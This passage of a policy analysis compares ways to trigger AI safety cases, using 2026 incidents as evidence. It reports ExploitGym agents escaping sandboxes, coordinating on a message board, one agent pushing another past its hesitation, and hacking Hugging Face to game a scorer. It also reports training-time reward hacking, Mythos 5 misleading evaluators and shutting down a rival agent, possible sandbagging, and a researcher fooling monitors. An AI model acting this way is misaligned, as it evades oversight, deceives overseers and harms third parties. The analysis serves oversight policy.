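A broader clause could cover any step taken mainly to escape the duty, as some tax laws do. But purpose is hard to prove, and a company that trains a smaller model has done nothing wrong. It would be better for the clause to target how developers measure capabilities. It could forbid them to drop a test after seeing the result, or to elicit less from a model in safety tests than they do when preparing it for customers.

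Making coverage permanent can weaken the incentive to reduce a hazard. From 1995 to 2018, the US Environmental Protection Agency kept major sources of hazardous pollution under stricter rules even if they later cut their emissions below the threshold. Critics of this "once in, always in" policy argued that it removed a reason to cut emissions. A developer that removes a dangerous ability from its model should be able to leave the stricter regime after someone else has checked that the ability is gone.

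France took the opposite approach in a 2019 law that applies some duties only after a company has exceeded the threshold for five consecutive years. This helps companies that grow only briefly, but the same rule would exempt nearly all AI models.

Outside testing is the most useful remedy for developers deliberately staying below a capability threshold, because it takes the measurement away from the company that would face extra requirements for crossing it. Anthropic itself recommends that third parties decide which developers must make a safety argument and also judge those arguments. But according to GovAI, Anthropic says broader outside review of its own reports is not yet feasible because no well-established organisations exist to do it. GovAI replies that promising to use such organisations would help create them.

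Outside testing fails if the developer chooses the testers, the version of the model and the date. The testers need the strongest version the company has, permission to fine-tune it, and the right to test at short notice. They also need to be paid the same regardless of what they find, or they will have the same reason as the developer to place the model below the threshold.

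## Dangers that capability thresholds do not register

Even an independent tester who measured a model perfectly could miss a danger, because a capability threshold usually covers one ability of one model. It leaves out how the model tends to behave, how its abilities combine, how many copies are running and what they can access. Thresholds also tend to omit harms that build up slowly and dangers that a company has dropped from its list. The tests themselves can also be dangerous. Most of these gaps contributed to an incident at OpenAI in July 2026.

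### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of tasks that measure how well a model can exploit software security flaws. It assigned each task to an agent, a copy of a model that works on its own with tools, and cut the agents off from the internet and from one another. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents got round both restrictions through a shared internal service and then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, without any human telling them to.

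Two models took part. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had rated High but not Critical in cybersecurity. The other, which did most of the work, was a research model of similar size that OpenAI never meant to release. The main attack ran from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and OpenAI realised on 20 July that its own agents were responsible.

Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the attack. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked. OpenAI (2026) had said, when it first disclosed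 its part in the break-in, that they were trying to get the test solutions. Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to solve as intended, and they were looking for a way to get a passing score anyway.

METR's counts are approximate. METR looked mostly at one week, used data that OpenAI supplied, and relied heavily on AI agents to read more than a thousand very long transcripts. OpenAI could also redact non-public information, though METR says that, except where noted, the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions.

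Other companies have had similar problems. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that, according to METR, Anthropic had described agents escaping their sandboxes to cheat on tasks. The article also says METR had documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies. These reports make it unlikely that the cause was specific to OpenAI, but they don't show that the other incidents were as serious.

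### Which duties applied during the test

OpenAI's policy imposed several duties when a model was rated High in cybersecurity, but most of them took effect only after the testing stage. The table applies the April 2025 version of the *Preparedness Framework*, and the rules OpenAI added after the incident, to the tests running on 8 July.

| Duty | When it begins | In force on 8 July? |
|---|---|---|
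| Security controls at the High standard | When a model reaches High | Yes |
| Safeguards against misuse | Before external release | No |
| Safeguards against a misaligned model | Before large-scale internal deployment | Doubtful, since OpenAI treats testing as research |
| Halt to further development | At Critical, until OpenAI has set standards for safeguards | No, as OpenAI had declared neither model Critical |
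| Monitoring of all reinforcement learning and tests with tools | At the capability of GPT-5.6 Sol or above | No, introduced afterwards |
| An approved safety case for research jobs that run agents | Before the job runs | No, introduced afterwards |

The filters that block dangerous cyber requests were off during the test. This was consistent with the *Preparedness Framework*, which calls for testing a version of the model that almost never refuses, because refusals would hide what the model can do.

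OpenAI's policy covers models it plans to release and internal agents that substantially advance the frontier. It can also cover a model during development if OpenAI's forecasts justify it. But the duties that begin at release would never have applied to the research model, because OpenAI didn't intend to release it. As described earlier, it is disputed whether either model had reached Critical. If the research model had, the duty to halt would have applied before anyone declared it Critical.

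### What a model tends to do

Capability tests measure whether a model can break into a system, but not how likely it is to try when nobody has asked. After the incident, OpenAI tested that likelihood by giving its models cyber tasks again, this time with the instructions and surrounding software that its customers' products use. The models' tendency to compromise computer infrastructure fell more than 100-fold in preliminary experiments. They were as skilled as before, so the result of a skill-based threshold would have been the same for both setups.

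Training had probably strengthened the research model's tendency to cheat and to probe the surrounding infrastructure. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It exploited a flaw in the testing setup to copy the original, and earned a high reward. OpenAI's technical report on the incident says that such cheating and probing became more common during training runs that contributed to the model. A later version of a model can therefore be more dangerous than an earlier one with the same skills.

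A threshold on the tendency itself would close part of this gap. OpenAI now has a test of that tendency, the one on which Astra did far better than GPT-5.6 Sol. But the result depends heavily on the setup. If a model attacked in 50% of bare tests and a customer's setup cut that 100-fold, to 0.5%, the model would exceed a 1% limit in the bare tests but not in the customer's setup. The policy would have to specify the setup, and the developer would have to argue that real use resembled it.

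OpenAI also wrote the test after seeing the failure. The day before OpenAI disclosed the break-in, its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) described another model, trained for long tasks, that had failed in new ways during limited internal use. The company's existing tests had missed these failures, and OpenAI paused access to the model. Thresholds can cover tendencies that developers already know about, but the first sign of a new tendency is likely to be an incident.

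### Abilities that are dangerous together

OpenAI singled out the combination of High cyber ability and long-range autonomy because a model with both might get past the company's sandboxes and monitoring, which could weaken OpenAI's protection against every other risk. Yet OpenAI made long-range autonomy a "research category", which has no High or Critical level of its own.

*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a forum post from April 2025, objected that only the cybersecurity category triggered safeguards against misalignment, and doubted that the cybersecurity threshold was in the right place. A very autonomous model slightly below High in cybersecurity would not have needed those safeguards.

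The July agents had both abilities. They kept going for days, and METR calls the research model "highly-persistent". Better thresholds could largely close this gap. Abilities can't be added up like the stocks at a chemical site, but a policy can lower the threshold for one ability when another is high, as long as somebody has thought of that combination. For example, it could require misalignment safeguards at a cyber level just below High for any model that can work unsupervised for a day.

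### Many copies working together

METR found that the agents reached milestones that none of them could have reached alone. Some risked failing their own tasks by running experiments to get information for the others. One agent became a coordinator and sent roughly a tenth of all the assignments on the message board. Of 30 agents that METR picked at random, nine had taken on work that traced back to the coordinator.

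Agents that share their progress can be much more likely to complete an attack than agents working separately. Suppose an attack takes four steps, and each agent has a 1% chance of completing each one. An agent working alone completes the attack once in 100 million tries. If 1,200 agents work separately, the chance that any of them completes it is about 1 in 80,000. But if all 1,200 try each step and share each success so that all can build on it, the chance is above 99.99%. Real agents often fail for the same reasons, which would lower the last figure, but even a much lower one would be far above what tests of single agents suggest.

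Agents also changed one another's behaviour. OpenAI describes one that recognised it should not run code on an outside company's systems and stopped. Another agent then told it to go ahead and gave it a six-minute deadline, which it took as authorisation. Other agents declined to take part. The group's tendency therefore differed from that of any one copy.

Developers could test groups of agents as well as single ones and set a threshold on what the group achieves, but the right group size is hard to choose. OpenAI has used 10,000 agents together on a single mathematical problem, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), so a test of 1,200 would not have covered the company's own research. A trigger on the number of agents that can reach any shared system would be easier to apply. The developer would then have to argue either that the agents are isolated or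 that the group is safe even if they are not.

### Where a model runs and how much people use it

Moving a model from an isolated research computer to its developer's own network changes the damage it can do but not its abilities. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI's models can then reach the internet and the company's Slack messages, source code and infrastructure. OpenAI regards this as a major change in risk. In the July tests, some agents could also reason for far longer than OpenAI's products allow, and those that reasoned longer were more likely to find and use the message board.

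OpenAI's framework partly covers changes of setting. It requires new tests after a significant change in how the company deploys a model, such as allowing customers to fine-tune it, if the existing reports no longer reasonably apply. The listed examples don't include growth in the number of users, which can make a rare failure common. A model that does something harmful once in a million sessions will do it about once every three years at 1,000 sessions a day, and about ten times a day at ten million.

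A lower capability threshold would not catch dangers that come from wider use or new access, because the model does not change. A better rule would reopen the safety case after every tenfold increase in use, or whenever the model gains access to a new kind of system. The developer already has the usage figures from billing its customers.

### Faults in the test environment

A threshold can't control the test that determines whether a model has crossed it. To find out how dangerous its models were, OpenAI had to give them difficult hacking tasks with some safeguards off. If a policy requires a safety argument only after such a test, the test itself goes ahead without one.

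Several faults in the environment added to the danger. The 898 ExploitGym tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. These made up 22% of the set but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. The agents rarely gave up, and some turned to riskier methods as they kept working. OpenAI was also not running its automated monitors, which read its models' written reasoning, on these tests. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in.

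According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI's report describes several warning signs that the company missed or failed to act on. In late May an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a security tool flagged unusual activity, and the staff on call advised that the test didn't have to stop. On 5 July investigators found that agents had gained administrator-level control of the shared service. OpenAI repaired the service and resumed testing on 7 July.

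This gap, more clearly than the others, needs a safety argument for an activity instead of a model. Such an argument would cover everything the agents could reach, what the monitors would catch, who could stop the run, and whether an agent with an impossible task could stop safely. It might still have been wrong, because OpenAI had tested this sandbox beforehand and the agents got out through flaws that nobody had known about. An argument that relied on the sandbox alone would probably have passed review and failed in use. If the argument had been required to assume that the sandbox would fail, it would have needed the monitors that OpenAI left off.

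OpenAI has since moved towards this. 日本時事新聞 reports that the company now surrounds frontier training with three layers of isolation and has its strongest models try to break through them. It also monitors all output from its frontier models during research.

### Slow harms and dropped categories

OpenAI's framework tracks a danger only if it is plausible, measurable, severe and new, and its harm is either immediate or impossible to remedy. The last criterion excludes most harms that build up gradually across a society. If a chatbot with 500 million users gravely harmed the mental health of one in 50,000 of them, it would harm 10,000 people a year, enough to match the "thousands" in OpenAI's definition of severe harm. But testers might see nothing alarming in any single conversation, and the company could change the chatbot once it noticed the pattern.

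The criterion is defensible, because a gate before release is most valuable when nobody can undo the harm afterwards, and a harm that depends on years of use is hard to test for in advance. But the developer can correct a slow harm only if someone is looking for it. A better threshold would help little with this, while a regular review of the product's effects, due at fixed intervals or as use grows, would help more.

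OpenAI removed persuasion from its tracked categories in April 2025 because it did not fit the company's definition of severe harm. The company said many persuasion risks need solutions "at a systemic or societal level". It still bans using its products to manipulate political views, investigates influence operations, and studies how its models affect users' emotional well-being. It also relies on its Model Spec, a public document that sets out how its models should behave but does not trigger a safety argument before release. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that when OpenAI rewrote the document in October 2026, the company acknowledged that its current models did not yet fully reflect it.

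The law has since led OpenAI to cover the danger again. Its Frontier Governance Framework (OpenAI, 2026), the compliance document described earlier, covers both harmful manipulation and loss of control. The framework defines loss of control partly as a model evading the controls of its developer or user, which fairly describes the July incident. This definition concerns what a model does, so it covers tendencies that a capability threshold misses. But the framework covers internal use unevenly, which limits its value for tests of unreleased models.

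Anthropic removed cyber operations from its policy in 2026, having previously listed them as an ability that needed investigation but had no formal threshold. Under version 3.0, the ability to break into well-defended systems would not by itself put a Claude model over any of the four thresholds. Adding a threshold for cyber operations would close this gap, and one for persuasion would do the same if testers could agree on how to measure it. A policy could also require a company to argue in writing that a category is safe to drop, as it does when it argues that a model is safe to release. Outsiders could then at least see the reasons and test them against later incidents.

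### Other events that could start the duty

A policy could use an incident, access to tools, scale or the passage of time as its trigger instead of a capability level. The July incident offers a rough test of each in hindsight.

| Trigger | When it would have started the duty | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A finding that the model is Critical | Not before the break-in | Needs the dangerous test first |
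| An incident, such as an agent reaching the internet without permission | Late May | Somebody has to notice it and report it |
| Tools, such as the ability to run code | Before training began | Covers nearly all frontier research |
| More than 1,000 agents sharing a service | At the latest when the July tests began | A company could split the agents into smaller groups |
| Six months since the last safety case | Depends on the calendar | Unrelated to what the agents were doing |

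A trigger based on internet access would have failed because OpenAI believed the agents had none, even though internet access made the attack possible. Triggers based on tools should therefore depend on what the agents can run, or on which systems they share with anything that is online.

OpenAI now uses the broadest of these triggers. Raj (2026), in *Stopped in 35 secs*, reports that every research job involving agents must link to an approved safety case. This requirement no longer depends on a capability finding. A central service called Control Room gives each job an identity and checks it whenever the job needs output from a model. The service can cut off that output within 35 seconds of an instruction to stop, and all requests are refused if the service fails. The protection the requirement gives depends on how specific the safety cases are, since a company could link thousands of different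 jobs to one general document. OpenAI also approves the cases itself.

An incident trigger is narrower and would produce fewer documents. According to The Decoder, METR has proposed that companies log incidents of agent misbehaviour and investigate the most serious ones in depth. The investigators, ideally from outside the company, would try to identify the motives behind the behaviour and how training produced them. OpenAI says it now investigates every safeguard failure, whether or not it caused harm, and discloses it where possible and appropriate. Any employee can propose disclosing an incident, and the Safety Advisory Group settles any disagreement.

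Such a trigger depends heavily on how quickly incidents are detected. In July, agents had internet access for 11 days before an alert led OpenAI to them. On 20 September, an agent in training got a question through to an outside chatbot, and monitors detected this within 15 minutes. A person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the run continued for about two and a half hours. OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October.

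An incident trigger also has some of the problems of a capability threshold. Someone has to decide whether an event is serious enough, and the staff on call in June decided that theirs was not. Companies may also become less willing to look for incidents or to let outsiders see them. METR acknowledges that it was conscious of this risk when it investigated OpenAI, and that the risk influenced some drafting and redaction decisions. A commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior*, the forum version of METR's report, suggested that the law should compel companies to submit to investigation once an incident passes a set severity. Companies could then no longer refuse an investigation, but they would still have an incentive to classify incidents as minor.

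An incident trigger is best used to reopen an existing safety case. If an agent gets out of a sandbox, any safety case that relied on that sandbox should stop counting until the sandbox has been repaired and retested. In May this would have affected a few kinds of training and testing, and nobody would have had to judge how capable the models were.

### Whether other laws can cover the rest

Supporters of capability thresholds can reply that a trigger doesn't need to catch every danger, because other laws apply to AI companies. Courts can penalise negligence and deceptive business practices regardless of how a model scores on tests. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, called the Hugging Face break-in one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". If a legislature tried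 to cover all these dangers with thresholds, the list would be very long and soon out of date.

The reply is persuasive for slow harms. A court can look at what happened to users over several years, evidence that no test before release can provide, and it can order the company to change the product. The prospect of paying damages also gives a company a reason to watch for problems that its safety policy leaves out.

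The case for relying on courts is much weaker for sudden harms. California sued four months after the break-in, and a lawsuit can't undo a release of stolen weights or a pandemic. Laws against hacking usually require a person to have acted intentionally, and no one at OpenAI directed the agents. Courts also can't act unless someone discovers the harm. Hugging Face noticed the intrusion itself, but a smaller victim might not have. A company should therefore have to make its safety argument before any test that gives capable agents hacking tasks with the safeguards off, regardless of the model's rating or what a court might decide afterwards.

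## Regular reports and company-wide duties in place of a trigger

A company can be required to argue that its work is safe regardless of how its models score on tests. This duty can start on a fixed date, when the company reaches a certain size, or whenever it makes a new frontier model. Anthropic has reported on a regular schedule since February 2026, and several laws impose lighter duties based on company size. Requiring a safety argument for every new frontier model is mostly still a proposal, though OpenAI comes close with its rule that research jobs with agents must link to an approved safety case.

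### Anthropic's Risk Reports

Anthropic's regular reports began as practice for its affirmative case. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) assessed the chance that the company's deployed models would take misaligned actions that contributed substantially to a catastrophe. They concluded that the risk was very low but not fully negligible, and described the report as practice for possible future duties under the Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic published it with two reviews, one by its own staff and one by METR. When the company later dropped the affirmative case because it would not bind itself unilaterally, it kept the reports and set a regular schedule for them.

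Since version 3.0 of its policy, Anthropic has promised a Risk Report every three to six months. According to thezvi, each report must cover how a catastrophe could happen, the evidence, the safeguards and the resulting risk, and review the company's past decisions. Anthropic is meant to be candid about the risk its models pose even when competitors' models already pose as much. The first report came out on 24 February 2026 and the second on 14 August, so the third should be due by about mid-February 2027.

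The August report covered the company's models up to 15 July. These included Claude Mythos 5 and an unreleased "Model 2", which only Anthropic's staff could use and which Anthropic judged slightly more capable overall. A safety case due before release would not have covered Model 2.

Outside review is mandatory only if a report is heavily redacted and covers a highly capable model. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can also ask for one, but thezvi writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that it had not done so. Otherwise Anthropic has promised only to "work towards a practice of" public outside review. METR's reviews of the first two reports therefore seem to have been voluntary on Anthropic's part.

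### The August 2026 argument about misalignment

The August report is 186 pages long and covers misalignment in high-stakes settings, automated research, and chemical and biological weapons. The misalignment section is the most formal and the closest to a safety case, because Anthropic breaks its argument into numbered claims and gives evidence for each.

The February edition had the same form. Anthropic's first claim was about what it expected before testing the model, based on its experience with earlier models, the incentives in training, and researchers' difficulty in producing a coherently or subtly misaligned model. The second relied on tests before deployment, in which staff had found no dangerous, coherent goals and only limited misalignment in particular contexts. In August, Anthropic also argued that its models were unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and could not easily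 exploit gaps in its monitoring.

A catastrophe would require a model to pursue a harmful goal, have the hidden ability to carry it out, and get past the monitors. Anthropic argues that each is unlikely, so all three together are even less likely. But one error could undermine all three claims. Kumari reports in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that Anthropic acknowledged three such possibilities. Its models may recognise tests more consistently, and understand their monitoring better, than its researchers believe. They may also underperform on purpose, either because a person told them to or to improve their chances of deployment.

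Suppose, for illustration, that each of the three steps has a one in ten chance. If they are independent, the chance of all three happening is 1 in 1,000. If there is also a 5% chance that the models recognise nearly every test, in which case each step has a one in two chance, the combined risk rises to about 7 in 1,000. Nearly nine-tenths of that risk comes from the scenario in which the tests were misleading. A reader who sees separate claims, each with its own evidence, could easily overestimate how much they support one another.

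Anthropic raised its rating of this risk from "very low" to "low", although it thought the evidence could still plausibly support the old rating. ITmedia's *Mythos 5が「手段を選ばず」「人間を欺き」「競合排除」 AnthropicはフロンティアAIのリスク評価を1段階引き上げ* describes the behaviour behind the change. Mythos 5 sometimes misled evaluators or users about the quality of its work and tried to get round its test environment's restrictions. When several agents competed for resources in a shared workspace, it shut down a rival. Staff had designed these controlled tests to bring out extreme behaviour, so the results show what the model can do under pressure but are little guide to how often it would do so in ordinary use.

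### An error the February report missed

The August report also corrected a mistake about biological weapons. According to *Anthropic 11 месяцев принимала чаты с отключёнными фильтрами биооружия* (2026), a Russian news report, the classifiers that block help with such weapons were off for 11 months on the platforms Anthropic uses to collect human feedback. About 50,000 vetted contractors held 133 million conversations there between May 2025 and April 2026. An internal setting had switched off both the blocking and the logging, so Anthropic's monitoring could not reveal the problem.

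After finding the gap, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 search the conversations. The model flagged 1,197, including 757 from the company's own teams, and 62 got a close reading. Anthropic found no clear malicious use, but it said the discovery made it more likely that other unknown problems exist.

The gap opened in the same month that Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards and wrote the Safeguards Report to justify them. Neither that threshold-triggered report nor the February Risk Report, which did not treat the feedback platforms as a source of risk, revealed it. But the company had to publish another report in August regardless, so it had an occasion to correct the record. A company that writes a single safety case at a threshold has no such occasion unless its policy specifies when to reopen the case.

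This is the best argument for reporting on a regular schedule. thezvi was sceptical of the reports at first but now welcomes them, because Anthropic disclosed alarming things that it did not have to. He says his approval assumes the company is not silently leaving out the worst.

Anthropic also gave Mythos 5 access to internal documents and published the model's review of the report's honesty. The review found the report mostly candid but criticised it for leaving out the most informative incident and for making one section more reassuring than the full record justified. Anthropic agreed that the criticism was fair. A review by one of the models under assessment is weak evidence that a report is honest, but specific complaints like these are useful because people with access can check them.

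### What METR's reviews found

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) call their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* "relatively lightweight" and based it only on the company's internal version of the report. METR had agreed to do the review before Anthropic announced wider access for outside evaluators. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part of the review but did neither. After Anthropic's comments, the reviewers clarified some wording and improved a method but changed none of their conclusions. thezvi, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, summarises METR as questioning the methodology while affirming that the risk was low.

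Someone who has only the report can judge whether the claims support the verdict, but can't check whether the claims are true. Better evidence on monitoring came from a separate exercise, in which a METR researcher spent weeks inside Anthropic acting in place of an AI model, and disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort (METR, 2026). However, the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also covered the notes and brainstorming behind the attack. METR concluded that current models, whose reasoning Anthropic can monitor, would find it very hard to do the same. That supports Anthropic's claim for now, but it would no longer do so if models learned to plan without leaving a readable record.

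METR has often accepted Anthropic's verdicts while doubting the arguments for them. In March, it accepted the verdict of the sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 but warned that the model's awareness of tests might weaken the alignment assessment. METR went further in May, in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, and found that the February report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. In its November review, METR accepted the verdict of low risk but questioned whether the models were still below the research threshold.

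If permission to proceed depended on a safety case, the May finding would be a reason to refuse it. Under Anthropic's policy, the finding led to a revision of the public report. METR (2026) expected the changes to follow what it had discussed with Anthropic, and reviewed them too. The policy did not require the company to hold back a model in the meantime.

The reviews also arrive late. By the dates METR lists, its review of the February report came out 73 days after the report, and its two reviews of the August report came out 67 and 83 days after that one. The last review appeared almost four months after the date to which the August report applied, and by then Anthropic had newer models, including Claude Opus 5.5. The February report became outdated even sooner. Its conclusion about automated research covered Opus 4.6 and less capable models, so it did not apply to Claude Mythos Preview,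 although Anthropic already had models of that class in February.

An outside body can also write the regular report. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed the risk from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI over the same period, from 16 February to 16 March. Using the same dates makes the companies easier to compare and stops any of them from choosing a flattering moment. METR finds this kind of periodic, company-level assessment "much more promising" than assessing a single model at release. METR has an interest in this conclusion, since it would be an obvious candidate to carry out more of these assessments, but some of the worst incidents of 2026 involved unreleased models, which supports its view. However, the four companies took part voluntarily, and a developer with more to hide could have declined.

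### Ball and Ramakrishnan's case for regulating companies

Ball and Ramakrishnan would place legal duties on large AI developers as organisations. The duties might apply once a company's total yearly spending on AI research or on computing power passes a set amount, and they would then cover all of the company's frontier work.

The first is that danger comes from more than a single model. Developers combine several models with other software, and the result depends on that software and on the computing power used to run it. The Hugging Face break-in, for example, involved two models, hundreds of agents and a shared service that connected them.

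The second is that definitions based on models go out of date, as compute thresholds do, and regulators struggle to update them. Spending has a similar problem, since inflation and growing budgets would push more companies above a fixed amount. But a company's total budget is a steadier sign of whether it works at the frontier than the number of operations in a single training run.

The third premise is that frontier systems cost hundreds of millions or billions of dollars and only five to ten American firms make them, so a trigger based on the company can cover the frontier while exempting almost everyone else. This is currently the most convincing premise, but also the most likely to weaken.

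The fourth is that nobody yet knows how large these risks are, so the first task of regulation is to find out. Inspectors who see a whole company can learn things that no model test covers, such as how it protects its algorithmic secrets and watches for insiders who might sabotage its safety systems. METR's work at Anthropic supports this. thezvi points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at public models could argue that progress had continued at its old pace, apart from a jump with Mythos. Adding the company's internal models raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 times to 1.9.

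Ball and Ramakrishnan also point to banking and insurance, where American regulators supervise companies because risky products change too quickly to regulate one by one. They do not want company-based rules to replace all others, and they deliberately leave open how strict the duties should be. A law built on their proposal could therefore require a full safety case for the whole company or only a yearly form.

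The main objection is that a small developer can build a dangerous model. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, as in Anthropic's example of a normal year, a company with a tenth of a leading developer's training budget could match its model about 25 months later. A company that distils someone else's model might need far less time and money. Ball and Ramakrishnan can reply that the leading companies would already have encountered the danger and reported it. That warning protects people only if legislators extend the rules to smaller companies before those companies catch up.

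A rule based on company size is also a threshold. If every model from a large company needs a safety case, the rule misses the dangerous models that small companies make. If small companies make one in ten of the dangerous models, the rule misses 0.38 a year, as many as the capability trigger does, and reviewers have to read a case for every model from a large company. Company size is the better trigger only if small companies make fewer of the dangerous models than capability tests would miss.

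### A short argument that grows with the risk

The third design requires a short argument for every frontier model before release, and more work only where that argument is weak. It resembles the short case for models below a threshold, except that the developer doesn't first use test results to sort models into those that need an argument and those that don't.

For example, a developer might begin by writing two pages on the most likely route to each kind of catastrophe and why the model can't or won't follow it. If the best reason is that the model fails every relevant test by a wide margin, the section on that danger ends there. If the reason is a filter, the developer has to add evidence that the filter works. If the reason is the model's good behaviour, the developer has to add evidence that the model wasn't behaving well only because it was being tested. If a colleague can refute every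 reason given for a danger, the developer has to write a full safety case, which an outside reviewer examines before the model goes any further.

An argument can also cover later models within a specified scope. According to METR (2025), Anthropic argued in its 2025 pilot that its assessment applied to future models in this way. The next short argument then only has to show that the new model falls within that scope, which saves work when a company releases several similar models in a year. But staff have to check this for every new model, and they will be under the same pressure to find it within the scope as they would be to find it below a threshold.

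Copying is a risk with any short case, but it matters more here because a weak answer that looks like the last accepted one is unlikely to lead to more work. Having someone from another team write the objections would help.

### How the designs compare

The table assumes the same 20 frontier models a year as the earlier calculation, made by five companies that each report twice a year.

| Design | Dangerous models it misses | Reviewers' work | Easiest way to avoid it | If the argument is poor |
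|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold-triggered safety case | Those wrongly placed below the threshold | About 5 full cases | Weak testing | The next step waits, if the policy has a gate |
| Regular report | Those too new for the last report | 10 long reports | Leaving out a model or an incident | The company revises it and carries on |
| Company-wide duty | Those from companies below the size line | Everything the large companies do | Moving spending to partners or affiliates | Depends on the law |
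| Short argument for every frontier model | Those whose weak answers nobody challenges | 20 short cases and about 5 full ones | Copying the last argument | Release can wait |

Regular reports eventually cover most models, but many go uncovered for months. Suppose that two of the 20 models are dangerous, that a dangerous model stays in use for a year if nobody catches it, and that reviewers catch nine out of ten bad arguments. If companies report every six months and publish a month after the cut-off date, a new model waits four months on average for its first report. Even if companies withdrew a model as soon as reviewers rejected the argument for it, the two dangerous models would be in use for a combined 9.6 months each year, compared with about 4.6 months under the capability trigger in the earlier calculation. Reporting every three months would reduce the 9.6 months to 6.9, still more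 than under the trigger.

Regular reports add more when they back up a trigger than when they replace it. If companies kept the trigger and also reported every six months, the reports would catch most of the models that the trigger missed, and the total would fall from 4.6 months to about 3.1. If companies wrote a short argument for every model before release, and those arguments missed one dangerous model in 20, the total would be about 3.5 months. These figures depend on untested assumptions, particularly that a company would withdraw a model after a bad report.

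Anthropic's policy gives little reason to expect that. thezvi considers the regular reports and the sign-offs by senior staff, the board and the trust the most important commitments in version 3.0, but sees nothing in the policy that is likely to bind the company in an important way. A stricter version could keep the regular reports and add a rule that if an outside reviewer found that a report did not support its conclusion, the company could not release a more capable model until it had answered the objection. Under that rule, METR's finding of May 2026 would have held back new releases, and Anthropic would have had a strong reason to involve reviewers before publication.

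### Thresholds inside the alternatives

All three designs still use thresholds to some extent. In a Risk Report, Anthropic still has to discuss whether it has crossed its capability thresholds. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reports that in August the company said AI was making its research significantly faster but did not yet believe the pace had doubled. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that Anthropic rated the risk from automated research as low with noticeably less conviction than before, because its best task-based tests had saturated. In November, METR's Ajeya Cotra, quoted by thezvi, said that on her reading the "dramatic acceleration" threshold had already been crossed.

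This dispute is of the same kind as the one over OpenAI's Critical level, but less was at stake because Anthropic had already written its argument and the reviewers had already read it. When the threshold is part of a regular report, the company has to write its argument whether or not it judges correctly that the threshold has been crossed, though a wrong judgment may still affect whether an outside review is mandatory.

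Requiring a short argument for every frontier model means defining "frontier", probably by training compute or by comparison with the best existing models. It also means setting a rule for when a longer argument is needed. A company can apply that rule loosely, but it has to give its reasons in writing, and a reviewer can dispute those more easily than a bare finding that the model is below the threshold.
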